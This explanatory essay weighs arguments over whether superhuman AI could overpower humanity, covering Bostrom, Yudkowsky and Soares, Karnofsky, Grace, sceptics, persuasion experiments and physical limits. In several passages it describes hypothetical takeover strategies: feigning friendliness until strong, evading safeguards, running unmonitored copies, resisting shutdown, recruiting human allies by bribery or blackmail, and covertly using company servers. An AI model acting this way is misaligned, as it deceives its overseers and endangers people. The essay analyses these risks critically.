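# Would a superhuman AI be able to overpower all of humanity?

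## What overpowering humanity means, and two arguments that AI could do it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize control of the world from humans. A few researchers have worried about this since the early 2000s, and the worry has spread well beyond specialists. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists signed a letter that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For a takeover to happen, some AI systems would have to attempt it and succeed.

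One can study whether AI could overpower humanity without settling whether any AI would try. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that humans, for some odd reason, keep designing AIs that coordinate with one another to overthrow them, and then considers who would win. By defeat he means that AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain every human. Subtly manipulating people, or leaving them less informed, does not count. Karnofsky considers ability first because he thinks it is grounds for worry by itself. Very few things on Earth could end civilisation if they "tried", and he thinks anyone about to build another should have to explain why it would not be dangerous.

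Some of the possible outcomes are harder to bring about than others. Disempowerment is humans' lasting loss of the ability to steer their own future, whether or not they survive. A takeover would cause it suddenly, but people could also lose control step by step, without an attack, as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture (gradual disempowerment). Extinction is a much stricter outcome because every human must die, so an argument that AI could seize power doesn't by itself show that it could kill everyone. An AI that commanded the world's armies and governments would have taken over even if eight billion people were still alive. Karnofsky also counts enslavement and containment as defeat, and both leave survivors.

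A superhuman AI is more capable than the most capable human at nearly all intellectual work, though perhaps only somewhat. A superintelligence is vastly more capable than any human, and perhaps than all humans working together. The older of the two main arguments for a successful takeover concerns superintelligence, while Karnofsky's own argument requires only AIs at about the human level.

### The argument from superior intelligence

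The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its standard vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage, in his terms, is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. The actor could be a state or a company as easily as an AI. Bostrom's reason for thinking that an AI might gain such a lead is a set of "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide that the researcher Katja Grace wrote in 2014, lists six of them with their uses:

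- intelligence amplification, by which an AI raises its own intelligence;
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escape;
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance and space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning the money that a takeover would cost.

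An AI need not start with all six skills, since one that was good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked. Bostrom's takeover scenario begins this way. Researchers build an AI that gets better and better at helping to improve itself, until it does most of that work and its intelligence rises rapidly. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly while it settles on a long-term plan and, if need be, escapes human control. It acts openly only when opposition can no longer stop it, perhaps by killing the humans at the outset.

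Bostrom calls a skill "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with that much skill at strategy and weapons research could overpower humanity almost by definition, so the dispute is over whether any AI would reach that level, and whether it would do so before others had something comparable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for general readers. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill every human being. This conclusion depends on the AI having both the motive and the ability to do so. They argue for the motive in other chapters and discuss ability in Chapter 6, "We'd Lose".

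Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict what will happen and steer towards chosen results. A superintelligence, by their definition, is much better than any human at almost every problem of this sort. A proviso, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his *Book Review*, limits this to problems that leave room for substantial improvement on human performance. They argue that humans came to dominate the Earth through intelligence, so a greater intelligence would displace them. The proviso matters because the argument depends on how much room for improvement there is in the skills that win wars.

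The next premise is that computers have hardware advantages over brains. Transistors switch billions of times a second, whereas a neuron fires about a hundred times. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, lists further advantages that the book claims for machines: larger memories, freedom from some human irrationality, and the ability to replicate within minutes. MIRI's essay *The Problem* suggests picturing, as a bare minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Ten thousand weeks is about 190 years, so the essay credits them with two centuries of scientific progress every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow this down, as traffic and checkout queues would slow a shopper whose car went a hundred times faster. It answers that very fast thinkers would treat every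 experiment as engineers treat a space probe, using long planning and simulations to reduce the number of slow tests they need. However, the two-century figure measures only thought, and the essay gives no estimate of how much of that thought would become working machinery in the same week.

The last premise, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue from history, is that when groups at different levels of technology have met, the more advanced one has usually brought weapons that the other did not know were possible. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their example of the Aztecs facing guns. Elsewhere they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 under fire from a modern army.

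This leaves open how the superintelligence would win, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not regard as a weakness. A person playing Stockfish, a leading chess program, cannot foresee its moves but can be sure of losing. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will end up in a glass of hot water, yet the cube will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares call predicting outcomes like these "easy calls". They consider humanity's defeat by a superintelligence an easy call too, but class the method of defeat among the "hard calls".

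Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but complains that the physical examples make the forecast sound as certain as a natural law. The complaint seems fair, because people are sure that ice melts only because they have a theory of heat and have often watched it happen, and nobody has observed a superintelligence in a conflict. The chess comparison is also imperfect, since chess players start with the same pieces, whereas humans would start with almost all the territory, factories and weapons. MIRI thinks the real world favours the stronger player even more than chess does, because it offers far more possible moves and because an AI could prepare many attacks at once and need only one of them to work.

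Yudkowsky and Soares's online companion to the chapter, *We'd Lose*, lists the objections that the printed text addresses, including that an AI is stuck inside a computer. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they reply that the internet already connects to the physical world. An AI could pay people to act for it, or steal their secrets and blackmail them. It could break into the systems that run critical infrastructure, and in time it could control robots. Their real-life example is Truth_Terminal, a language model with an X account, which asked its audience for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The episode shows that strangers will give an AI large sums, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a conflict, because the donors gave freely and had no reason to think they were helping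 an enemy.

Another objection is that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but they deny that humans know everything the laws permit. They imagine someone teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. He could follow every instruction and still not understand why the box grew cold. They expect a superintelligence to attack with technology that humans "didn't understand was allowed by the rules". This answers the objection as worded, but only by showing that unknown weapons are not ruled out. Whether a particular weapon, such as the microscopic self-replicating factories they have in mind, is possible and quick to build is an engineering question.

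In Part Two of the book, a fictional company trains an AI called Sable, which evades its safeguards, runs unmonitored copies of itself, gathers money and human helpers, and sabotages rival AI projects. It starts a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Three years later it makes itself superintelligent and converts the Earth to its own purposes, and everyone still alive dies. According to SuperSummary, the book predicts only the ending, and only if the world lets such a chain of events begin. Quirk worries that readers who find fault with the plot will think they have refuted the thesis. Faults in the plot would not refute the thesis, but the plot does not support it either.

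AI Frontiers also argues from the story that even an AI no brighter than a "moderately genius human" would beat humanity, because it could copy itself, think faster and never rest. For most of the plot, Sable is well short of superintelligence, although it can already prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It also runs on 200,000 processors that share their memories, and in sixteen hours it does as much thinking as one person would in at least 14,000 years, according to the book's figures, quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

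### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity if they came to outnumber humans and control more resources. He expects arguments like Bostrom's to convince many readers, but he does not think the danger depends on them.

His calculation borrows from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on "biological anchors", which estimates the computing power needed to train and to run an AI capable of transforming the economy. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a developer trains a single AI able to do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training takes 10^30 FLOP, and running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. When training ends, the developer can turn the same computing power to running copies:

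10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds of work

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to around 300 million years of work by one AI, or one year of work by 300 million copies. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would equal around 6% of that number. Karnofsky adds that there would be more than a thousand times as many copies as staff at Intel or Google, and more than a hundred times as many as people in the US armed forces, including reserves. These comparisons are by headcount, but copies that ran day and night at a human pace would work as many hours as 1.3 billion people with ordinary full-time jobs.

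The AIs could then add more copies of themselves by earning money to rent more hardware and by researching how to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks there could soon be billions of them.

Karnofsky's footnotes show that both inputs are guesses. His figure for the computing power needed to run one copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training is ten times her central estimate of the computing power that would be available in 2036, and about the 30th percentile of the training requirement under one of her more optimistic methods. Since the result is a ratio, an error in either number changes it proportionally. If running a copy took 10^15 FLOP per second, the workforce would fall to 30 million, and if training also took only 10^29 FLOP, it would fall to 3 million. Karnofsky points out that Cotra's central estimates together would give a larger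 workforce than his, because they put the training requirement so much higher, but they would also put the AI's arrival later. The exact figure deserves little trust, but the reasoning behind it is sturdier. As long as training takes vastly more computing power than running a copy, whoever has enough to create the first such AI can run a very large number of copies.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses a figure of similar size in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks what a national security adviser should make of 50 million people who suddenly appear somewhere in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate and taking ten mental steps for every one that the rest of the world takes. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Fifty million is a sixth of Karnofsky's number, but at ten times the speed they would have the thinking time of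 500 million people, and they would think far better. Amodei offers the number as an illustration and does not derive it. His formal definition mentions only "millions" of copies, running at 10 to 100 times human speed on the computing clusters he expects by about 2027.

He judges that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He rejects the view that AIs will inevitably choose to, but this doesn't change his estimate of their ability.

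People could shut down even a large workforce of AIs by unplugging the datacentre it runs in. Karnofsky argues that the AIs would therefore mostly behave well, as people do before a revolution, until they had property that was safe from shutdown. They could pay, deceive or threaten people into helping them, and these allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names. AIs could also exploit security holes to use a company's servers for their own purposes while making them appear busy with the company's work. From such a base they could earn money, recruit more people, develop weapons and build military equipment. He thinks keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because a single escaped AI could rent idle computing power and multiply. Amodei adds that AIs could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and that much human work already consists of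 carrying out the wishes of people the worker has never met.

### What both arguments assume

Both arguments assume that intelligence brings power, whether it is concentrated in one mind or spread over millions. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on this assumption most. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book that Grace quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power, and Grace has since raised her own objections. Karnofsky's argument assumes less, because human-level skill is already enough to run armies and economies. But he does assume that several hundred million more skilled workers would add power roughly in proportion to their number, even if they all had to work through a screen.

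The AI must then acquire the physical means to overpower humanity before humans understand what is happening and respond. Bostrom's AI must turn research into weapons, and Karnofsky's must turn money into land, factories and robots. Yudkowsky and Soares expect new technology to provide these means quickly. Karnofsky relies more on the robots and weapons that humans will have built and connected to AI for their own reasons.

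The AIs must also act together. Bostrom's scenario nearly guarantees this, because it has a single AI far ahead of everything else. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate, and his reply to the idea that many competing AIs would keep one another in check depends on that assumption. Without coordination, his 300 million AI workers would not be a single force, just as the 5 billion humans he compares them with are not.

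## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

People who expect an AI takeover often begin by observing that humans came to rule the Earth by being cleverer than other animals. Katja Grace disputes this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that human power comes mainly from sharing knowledge and working together, and that an AI somewhat cleverer than any person might therefore gain much less power than one would expect.

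### Where human power comes from

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. The accumulated intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them produced most of what Bob enjoys. Bob also lives among people who coordinate through banks and instant messages, whereas the most coordination Alice sees might be an occasional meeting of tribes. Even within Bob's society, genius seems to add little, since today's geniuses live much as other people do.

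Grace argues that an AI slightly smarter than a person should not be expected to invent slightly better weapons than people have, because people develop weapons as a society rather than individually. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. An AI twice as clever as any human could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, but the technology would be the same.

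This is a good argument against a lone AI of roughly human ability. It is much weaker against Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, which would amount to a society. Grace allows for this by treating the total amount of thinking that AIs do as an empirical quantity, which the usual argument leaves out. If all AIs together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world, but they probably could if they matched a million modern civilisations. It also matters how much of their thinking serves their own ends, since most of it might go into the work people gave them.

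She makes another large concession about knowledge. AIs can read most of what humans have written, and her best guess is that they would be better than humans at absorbing it and at coordinating. Some knowledge is harder for them to acquire because people pass it on by habit or build it into objects such as factories, whose owners may not understand everything that went into them. But if her guess is right, AIs could be even better able to compete than the simple story about individual intelligence implies.

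Intelligence is also only one source of power. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty help too, and AIs might have little of any of them. Their owners would probably keep whatever the AIs earned, the law might give them no rights, and employers might avoid them because nobody can verify their goals. Grace doubts that intelligence reliably makes up for such handicaps. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a modest advantage, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in politics.

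The income figures are weak evidence about AI, because clever people can't copy themselves or think at ten times the normal speed, and few of them are trying to seize power. The argument about handicaps seems stronger, but it depends on people keeping them in place. An AI with no legal right to property could still use the human allies that Karnofsky describes.

Grace adds that "human level" rises as people get better tools. An AI in 2022 could make art much faster than a person in 2015 could, but hardly faster than a person in 2022 with an AI art program. If people always have tools about as capable as the most advanced independent AI, the AI's advantage may be small. She expects it to be largest when events move fast, because a person needs time to pick up a tool and read the result. That delay hardly matters for a single important decision, just as the time it takes to use a calculator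 hardly matters for a large financial choice.

How far AI can surpass humans also depends on what she calls headroom, the gap between human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, and weather forecasting may have little because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors grow. She expects more headroom where humans use clumsy methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators, or where thinking time slows the work. In contests such as war or litigation, a small advantage may be enough to win, but the other side can also invest. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but does not think anyone has shown this for the tasks that matter.

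She also argues in this part of the essay that, for most goals, trying to take over the universe would take an absurd amount of resources. This bears on whether an AI would have a motive to try, not on whether it would succeed. She concludes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is a reasonable concern, but she cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

Critics of the essay reply that it shows, at most, that the first superhuman AIs may be too weak to overpower humanity. They argue that developers will keep building more capable ones, because people want things that are very hard to achieve, such as an end to all disease, and because competitors make each other's tasks harder. For example, if one party uses AI to win elections, its opponents will need a better AI. The critics conclude that AIs will eventually be capable enough to take over. They add that if groups of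 humans are more powerful than individuals, there will be groups of AIs too.

But the level of ability an AI would need to overpower humanity may rise too. An AI that could have conquered the world of 2022 might fail against people who had spent years learning to control AIs and had strong AI tools of their own, perhaps including AIs that police other AIs. Similarly, one soldier with a modern rifle could defeat many with swords, but no soldier today could come close to conquering the world, because everyone else's weapons improved as well. The disagreement is then about whether the abilities of the most dangerous AIs will grow faster than everyone else's ability to resist them. The critics expect AI to improve much faster than people learn to deal with it. Grace knew of no strong reason to expect very fast growth around the human level, though people can also fail to adapt to slow growth.

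### Chimpanzees and conquistadors

Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, but their survival in the wild now depends largely on what humans do with their forests. This shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that bears it no ill will, but not that the intelligence of individuals was enough. A person alone in the forest without clothes or tools would still be in danger. People with brains much like ours lived as scattered foragers for tens of thousands of years, and for most of that time they posed little threat to chimpanzees as a species. Nearly all the growth in human power came later, with little change in the brain, as Grace's account would predict.

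Chimpanzees could not have built up humanity's stock of knowledge, however long they had, so something about the human mind was necessary. A further small step in intelligence need not bring an equally enormous gain, though some people infer that it would. Grace points out that the small changes separating humans from other apes may have been ones that helped with communication. If so, they made shared culture possible, and an AI trained on human writing already has access to that culture.

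The Spanish conquests are a closer analogy in one respect, because small forces defeated large, organised states within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Yudkowsky and Soares use the Aztecs' first sight of guns to illustrate what an unknown technology can do.

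The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas depended on local allies, disease and civil war as well as guns. Steel and horses helped the Spanish greatly in battle, but tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs also fought beside Cortés at Tenochtitlan, greatly outnumbering his men. Smallpox had already swept the city and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, and Atahualpa had only just won a civil war against his brother when the Spanish arrived. Even then, the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

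The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the people they conquered either. They had better weapons, more experience of overseas conquest, and luck. So the conquests are evidence about technology and politics, and they support the link between intelligence and power only if intelligence can supply similar advantages. They do count against the idea that a small force must lose. Cortés could win with a smaller army than his enemy's because he found allies who had armies and already wanted the Aztecs gone. An AI could look for human allies in the same way, but it would lack some of his other advantages, such as immunity to the disease that was killing his opponents and a friendly power overseas that sent more men and supplies.

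### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Other critics dispute that minds can be ranked by intelligence at all. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do. He also called the belief that thought alone solves problems "thinkism", since many problems need slow experiments. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, and notes that two researchers who collected experts' definitions of intelligence found about 70.

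François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in the same year as Kelly that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to control the arms, and that people do most of their thinking with the language, books and tools that civilisation gives them. In a 2016 talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave examples of animals that humans struggle to control despite being more intelligent. He suggested that Stephen Hawking would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier, and noted that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat emus in the 1930s.

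The argument that AI could take over doesn't require intelligence to be measurable on a single scale. Bostrom lists six separate skills, and an AI far better than humans at strategy, hacking and weapons research would be dangerous even if some animals outperformed it at other tasks. Chollet's objection is harder to answer, since it implies that a brilliant mind with poor access to the world would achieve little. But companies are connecting AIs to the same libraries, laboratories and markets that make people powerful.

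In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), addressed to a blogger who takes the danger of extinction seriously, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. His November essay on the subject, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) gives the essay a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir.

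In his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander says he needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent" in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He adds that mental abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists have found this in humans, rats and primates, and the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. This is a fair answer to Kelly, but it does not answer Pinker's other claim, about the need for experiments.

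Some of the best-known sceptical remarks are about an AI's motives or about timing, rather than ability. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes Pinker mocking the idea that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has likewise argued that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species and not from intelligence. The usual answer is that an AI might want power because power helps with almost any goal. On timing, Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared fear of killer robots in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Even if all three are right, an AI that did attack might still win.

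The sceptics' predictions about AI capability have mostly been wrong. During the same *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, in 2022, Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Alexander recounts that the model could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots failed to see that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Later models answered such questions easily. Professional forecasters also underestimated progress. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which people with excellent records put the odds that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at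 2.3%. AI reached it in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Yudkowsky and Soares had used to show the power of their fictional AI, Sable.

Grace had allowed for something like this in a footnote. She observes that if no human can solve a problem, neither can human society, so an AI slightly better than the best mathematician might immediately surpass everyone. But mathematics doesn't require experiments, and a proof gives its author no control over anyone. The results of 2026 refute predictions that AI would stall. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI can outdo society at work that depends on experiments or other people's cooperation.

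Grace doubted that AI helping to improve AI would produce an intelligence explosion, since technology has always helped to improve technology. According to Williams, the research organisation METR now finds that Anthropic's models have been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This is much slower than an overnight leap, but faster than the ordinary feedback Grace had in mind. Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics and thinks their best arguments now concern only how fast and how far AI will advance.

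### Persuasion as a test case

An intelligent AI could gain power by persuading people, without controlling factories or weapons. Grace imagines a future in which AIs own nothing and cannot vote, but speak so movingly that people are constantly at risk of handing them power. Researchers have now run large-scale comparisons of AI with the most persuasive humans.

The early results were mixed. One experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with 30-to-60-second campaign advertisements on three policies and found practically no difference in persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test: four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, British participants rated their agreement with a political statement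 from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

The AI moved people by about 13 points, compared with a control group who chatted about something non-political. None of the human groups came close:

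| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards but were not measurably more persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters.

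The AI was more persuasive because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Nothing here suggests that the AI had found arguments that humans could not have imagined, as one might expect from Bostrom's superpower of social manipulation. That may not matter much in practice, since an AI used in a real campaign would not need to be slowed down.

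An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how persuasion grows with capability. It had 19 models argue with 76,977 people about 707 political issues. Models trained with ten times more computing power were only 1.6 points more persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Training aimed at persuasion could do more. When a second model picked the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies, a small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These figures suggest that persuasion can exceed the human level, but that scale alone raises it slowly.

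The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another of their experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraising canvassers raised them by about 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

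A takeover would require people to act against their own interests, not just change an opinion or give a few pence to a good cause. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes a little closer to testing this. In its experiment, about 2,000 people each chose one of five books, and the share who picked a sponsored one ranged from 22% to 61% across conditions, compared with 20% expected by chance. But picking a sponsored book was not necessarily against a person's interests.

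*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation by an AI on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, money or health, and in one condition told it to use manipulative techniques. Participants then made decisions with small sums at stake. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make it more successful, and results differed between countries and subjects. The study could not test manipulation that caused participants real harm, because that would be unethical.

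Nobody has measured whether an AI could persuade an engineer to disable a safeguard, or an officer to obey the AI, over weeks of contact and despite colleagues' warnings. The participants in these persuasion studies had agreed to talk to a stranger and had little to lose by changing their minds. An AI seeking accomplices could approach many people and would need only a few to agree, but anyone who refused might report it.

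## Physical limits on weapons, factories and killing everyone

An AI might design a weapon in an afternoon, but someone or something would still have to build it. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggests thinking about this delay as an economist would. Hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes, and extra intelligence does little for a task that is waiting on something else. He calls the benefit of adding more intelligence to a task the "marginal returns to intelligence", and he guesses that five things limit it:

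- the speed of the outside world, because cells grow and people reply at their own pace, and many experiments must wait for the result of the one before;
- a lack of data, as in particle physics, which has plenty of ingenious theories but few measurements that could decide between them;
- intrinsic complexity, which prevents anyone from predicting a chaotic system far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change habits;
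- the laws of physics.

Amodei expects these limits to hold powerful AI back badly at first, but less over time as it finds ways around many of them. Researchers might replace slow animal experiments with quicker laboratory methods, build instruments that collect the missing data, or make clinical trials cheaper. He treats physical laws as absolute and suggests no way around the unpredictability of chaotic systems. In biology, he thinks many more talented researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the usual rate, a week would bring ten weeks' worth of progress, whereas MIRI imagines two centuries' worth.

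In the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be bypassed. That is fair, but a fast takeover also requires the AI to quickly find ways around them.

Amodei describes an AI that helps people, and one that attacked them would face different limits. It could ignore safety rules and the law. But it would have to hide until it was strong enough to act openly, and large experiments and equipment orders are hard to hide. People who expect a takeover within a few years have mostly described two ways an AI could avoid relying on slow industry: machines so small that they need no ordinary factories, and robots that build more robots.

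### Molecular machines

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build objects, including more assemblers, by putting molecules precisely in place. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he analysed gears, bearings and whole factories made of stiff, diamond-like material, which he called diamondoid.

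This technology is so important to Yudkowsky because it can copy itself. In the Sable story, as The Spectator recounts it, tiny generators copy themselves every hour. At that rate, one machine would become 2^24, or nearly 17 million, in a day. An AI with such machines could start with almost no industry, and would need few human helpers and very little time. In a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with an internet connection getting unwitting people to make its first tiny factory. The factory would lead to "diamondoid bacteria" that spread around the world and killed everyone at once. He offered this scenario as a minimum, since he expected a real superintelligence to think of something better.

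Chemists argued about Drexler's machines long before this. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, objected that a machine could not pick up and place individual atoms, because the "fingers" holding them would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that assemble proteins. Smalley answered that cell machinery works in water and makes soft materials, so it does not show that anything similar could make diamond.

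In 2023 a physicist who writes as titotal looked into the research and found that only a few people had worked on building diamond this way, mostly through computer simulation, and that nobody had made even a small diamond structure. He thought an AI would need a long programme of laboratory work to get much further. Exact simulations of many interacting atoms take too much computing power, and the approximations that chemists use instead can be wrong, so someone has to check the results by experiment.

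Another objection is that machines copying themselves in the open would work under the same restrictions as bacteria, which have had billions of years to adapt to them. The machines could use only the elements around them, and they would have to get their energy from sunlight or ordinary chemical reactions. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution left a lot of room for improvement, because proteins hold their shape largely through weak forces and a designer could use stronger bonds. Human engineers have outdone evolution elsewhere. A jet flies much faster than any bird, but it can't build another jet from the materials around it. Nobody has shown that a machine could be much tougher than a bacterium and still copy itself as easily.

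Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the method of defeat is a "hard call" to predict, and that their argument needs no particular technology because a superintelligence would use something else if diamondoid machines turned out to be impossible. This reply defends the claim that some method exists better than the claim that it would be fast, because the speed in these stories comes from machines that double in number every hour. Without them, an AI would have to rely on things that grow more slowly or that humans control.

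### A robot economy

The best-known scenario that relies on ordinary machinery is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI despite signs that it is misaligned. The AI designs a successor loyal to it, and by mid-2028 the successor is a superintelligence that advises the government. The United States and China each fear the other's weapons, so they set up special economic zones where AI plans the work and most regulations do not apply. Human workers build the factories, following instructions the AI sends to their phones and glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month.

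In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a single one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both. The agreement is really a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. Robots and factories spread across the world, and people live comfortably in jobs that no longer matter. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that humans are in the way. It kills most of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

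AI 2027 estimates that the zones could double in about a year without outside help, and faster if they traded with the human economy. It supports this estimate with comparisons. The human economy doubles about every twenty years, but a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and some insects multiply in weeks. It also cites how quickly countries converted their factories to make weapons in the Second World War.

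A million robots a month is not an absurd number, since carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year and a humanoid robot weighs a small fraction of what a car does. The later growth is more doubtful. If production started at a million a month and doubled once a year, the zones would build about 32 million more robots by mid-2030. That is around two and a half times the workforce of American manufacturing, which is a great deal of labour but may not be enough to fill zones around the world and large parts of the ocean. If production doubled every three months, the total would be about 270 million. The comparison with a car factory doesn't show which growth rate is more realistic, because a car factory doesn't build more car factories and depends on thousands of suppliers.

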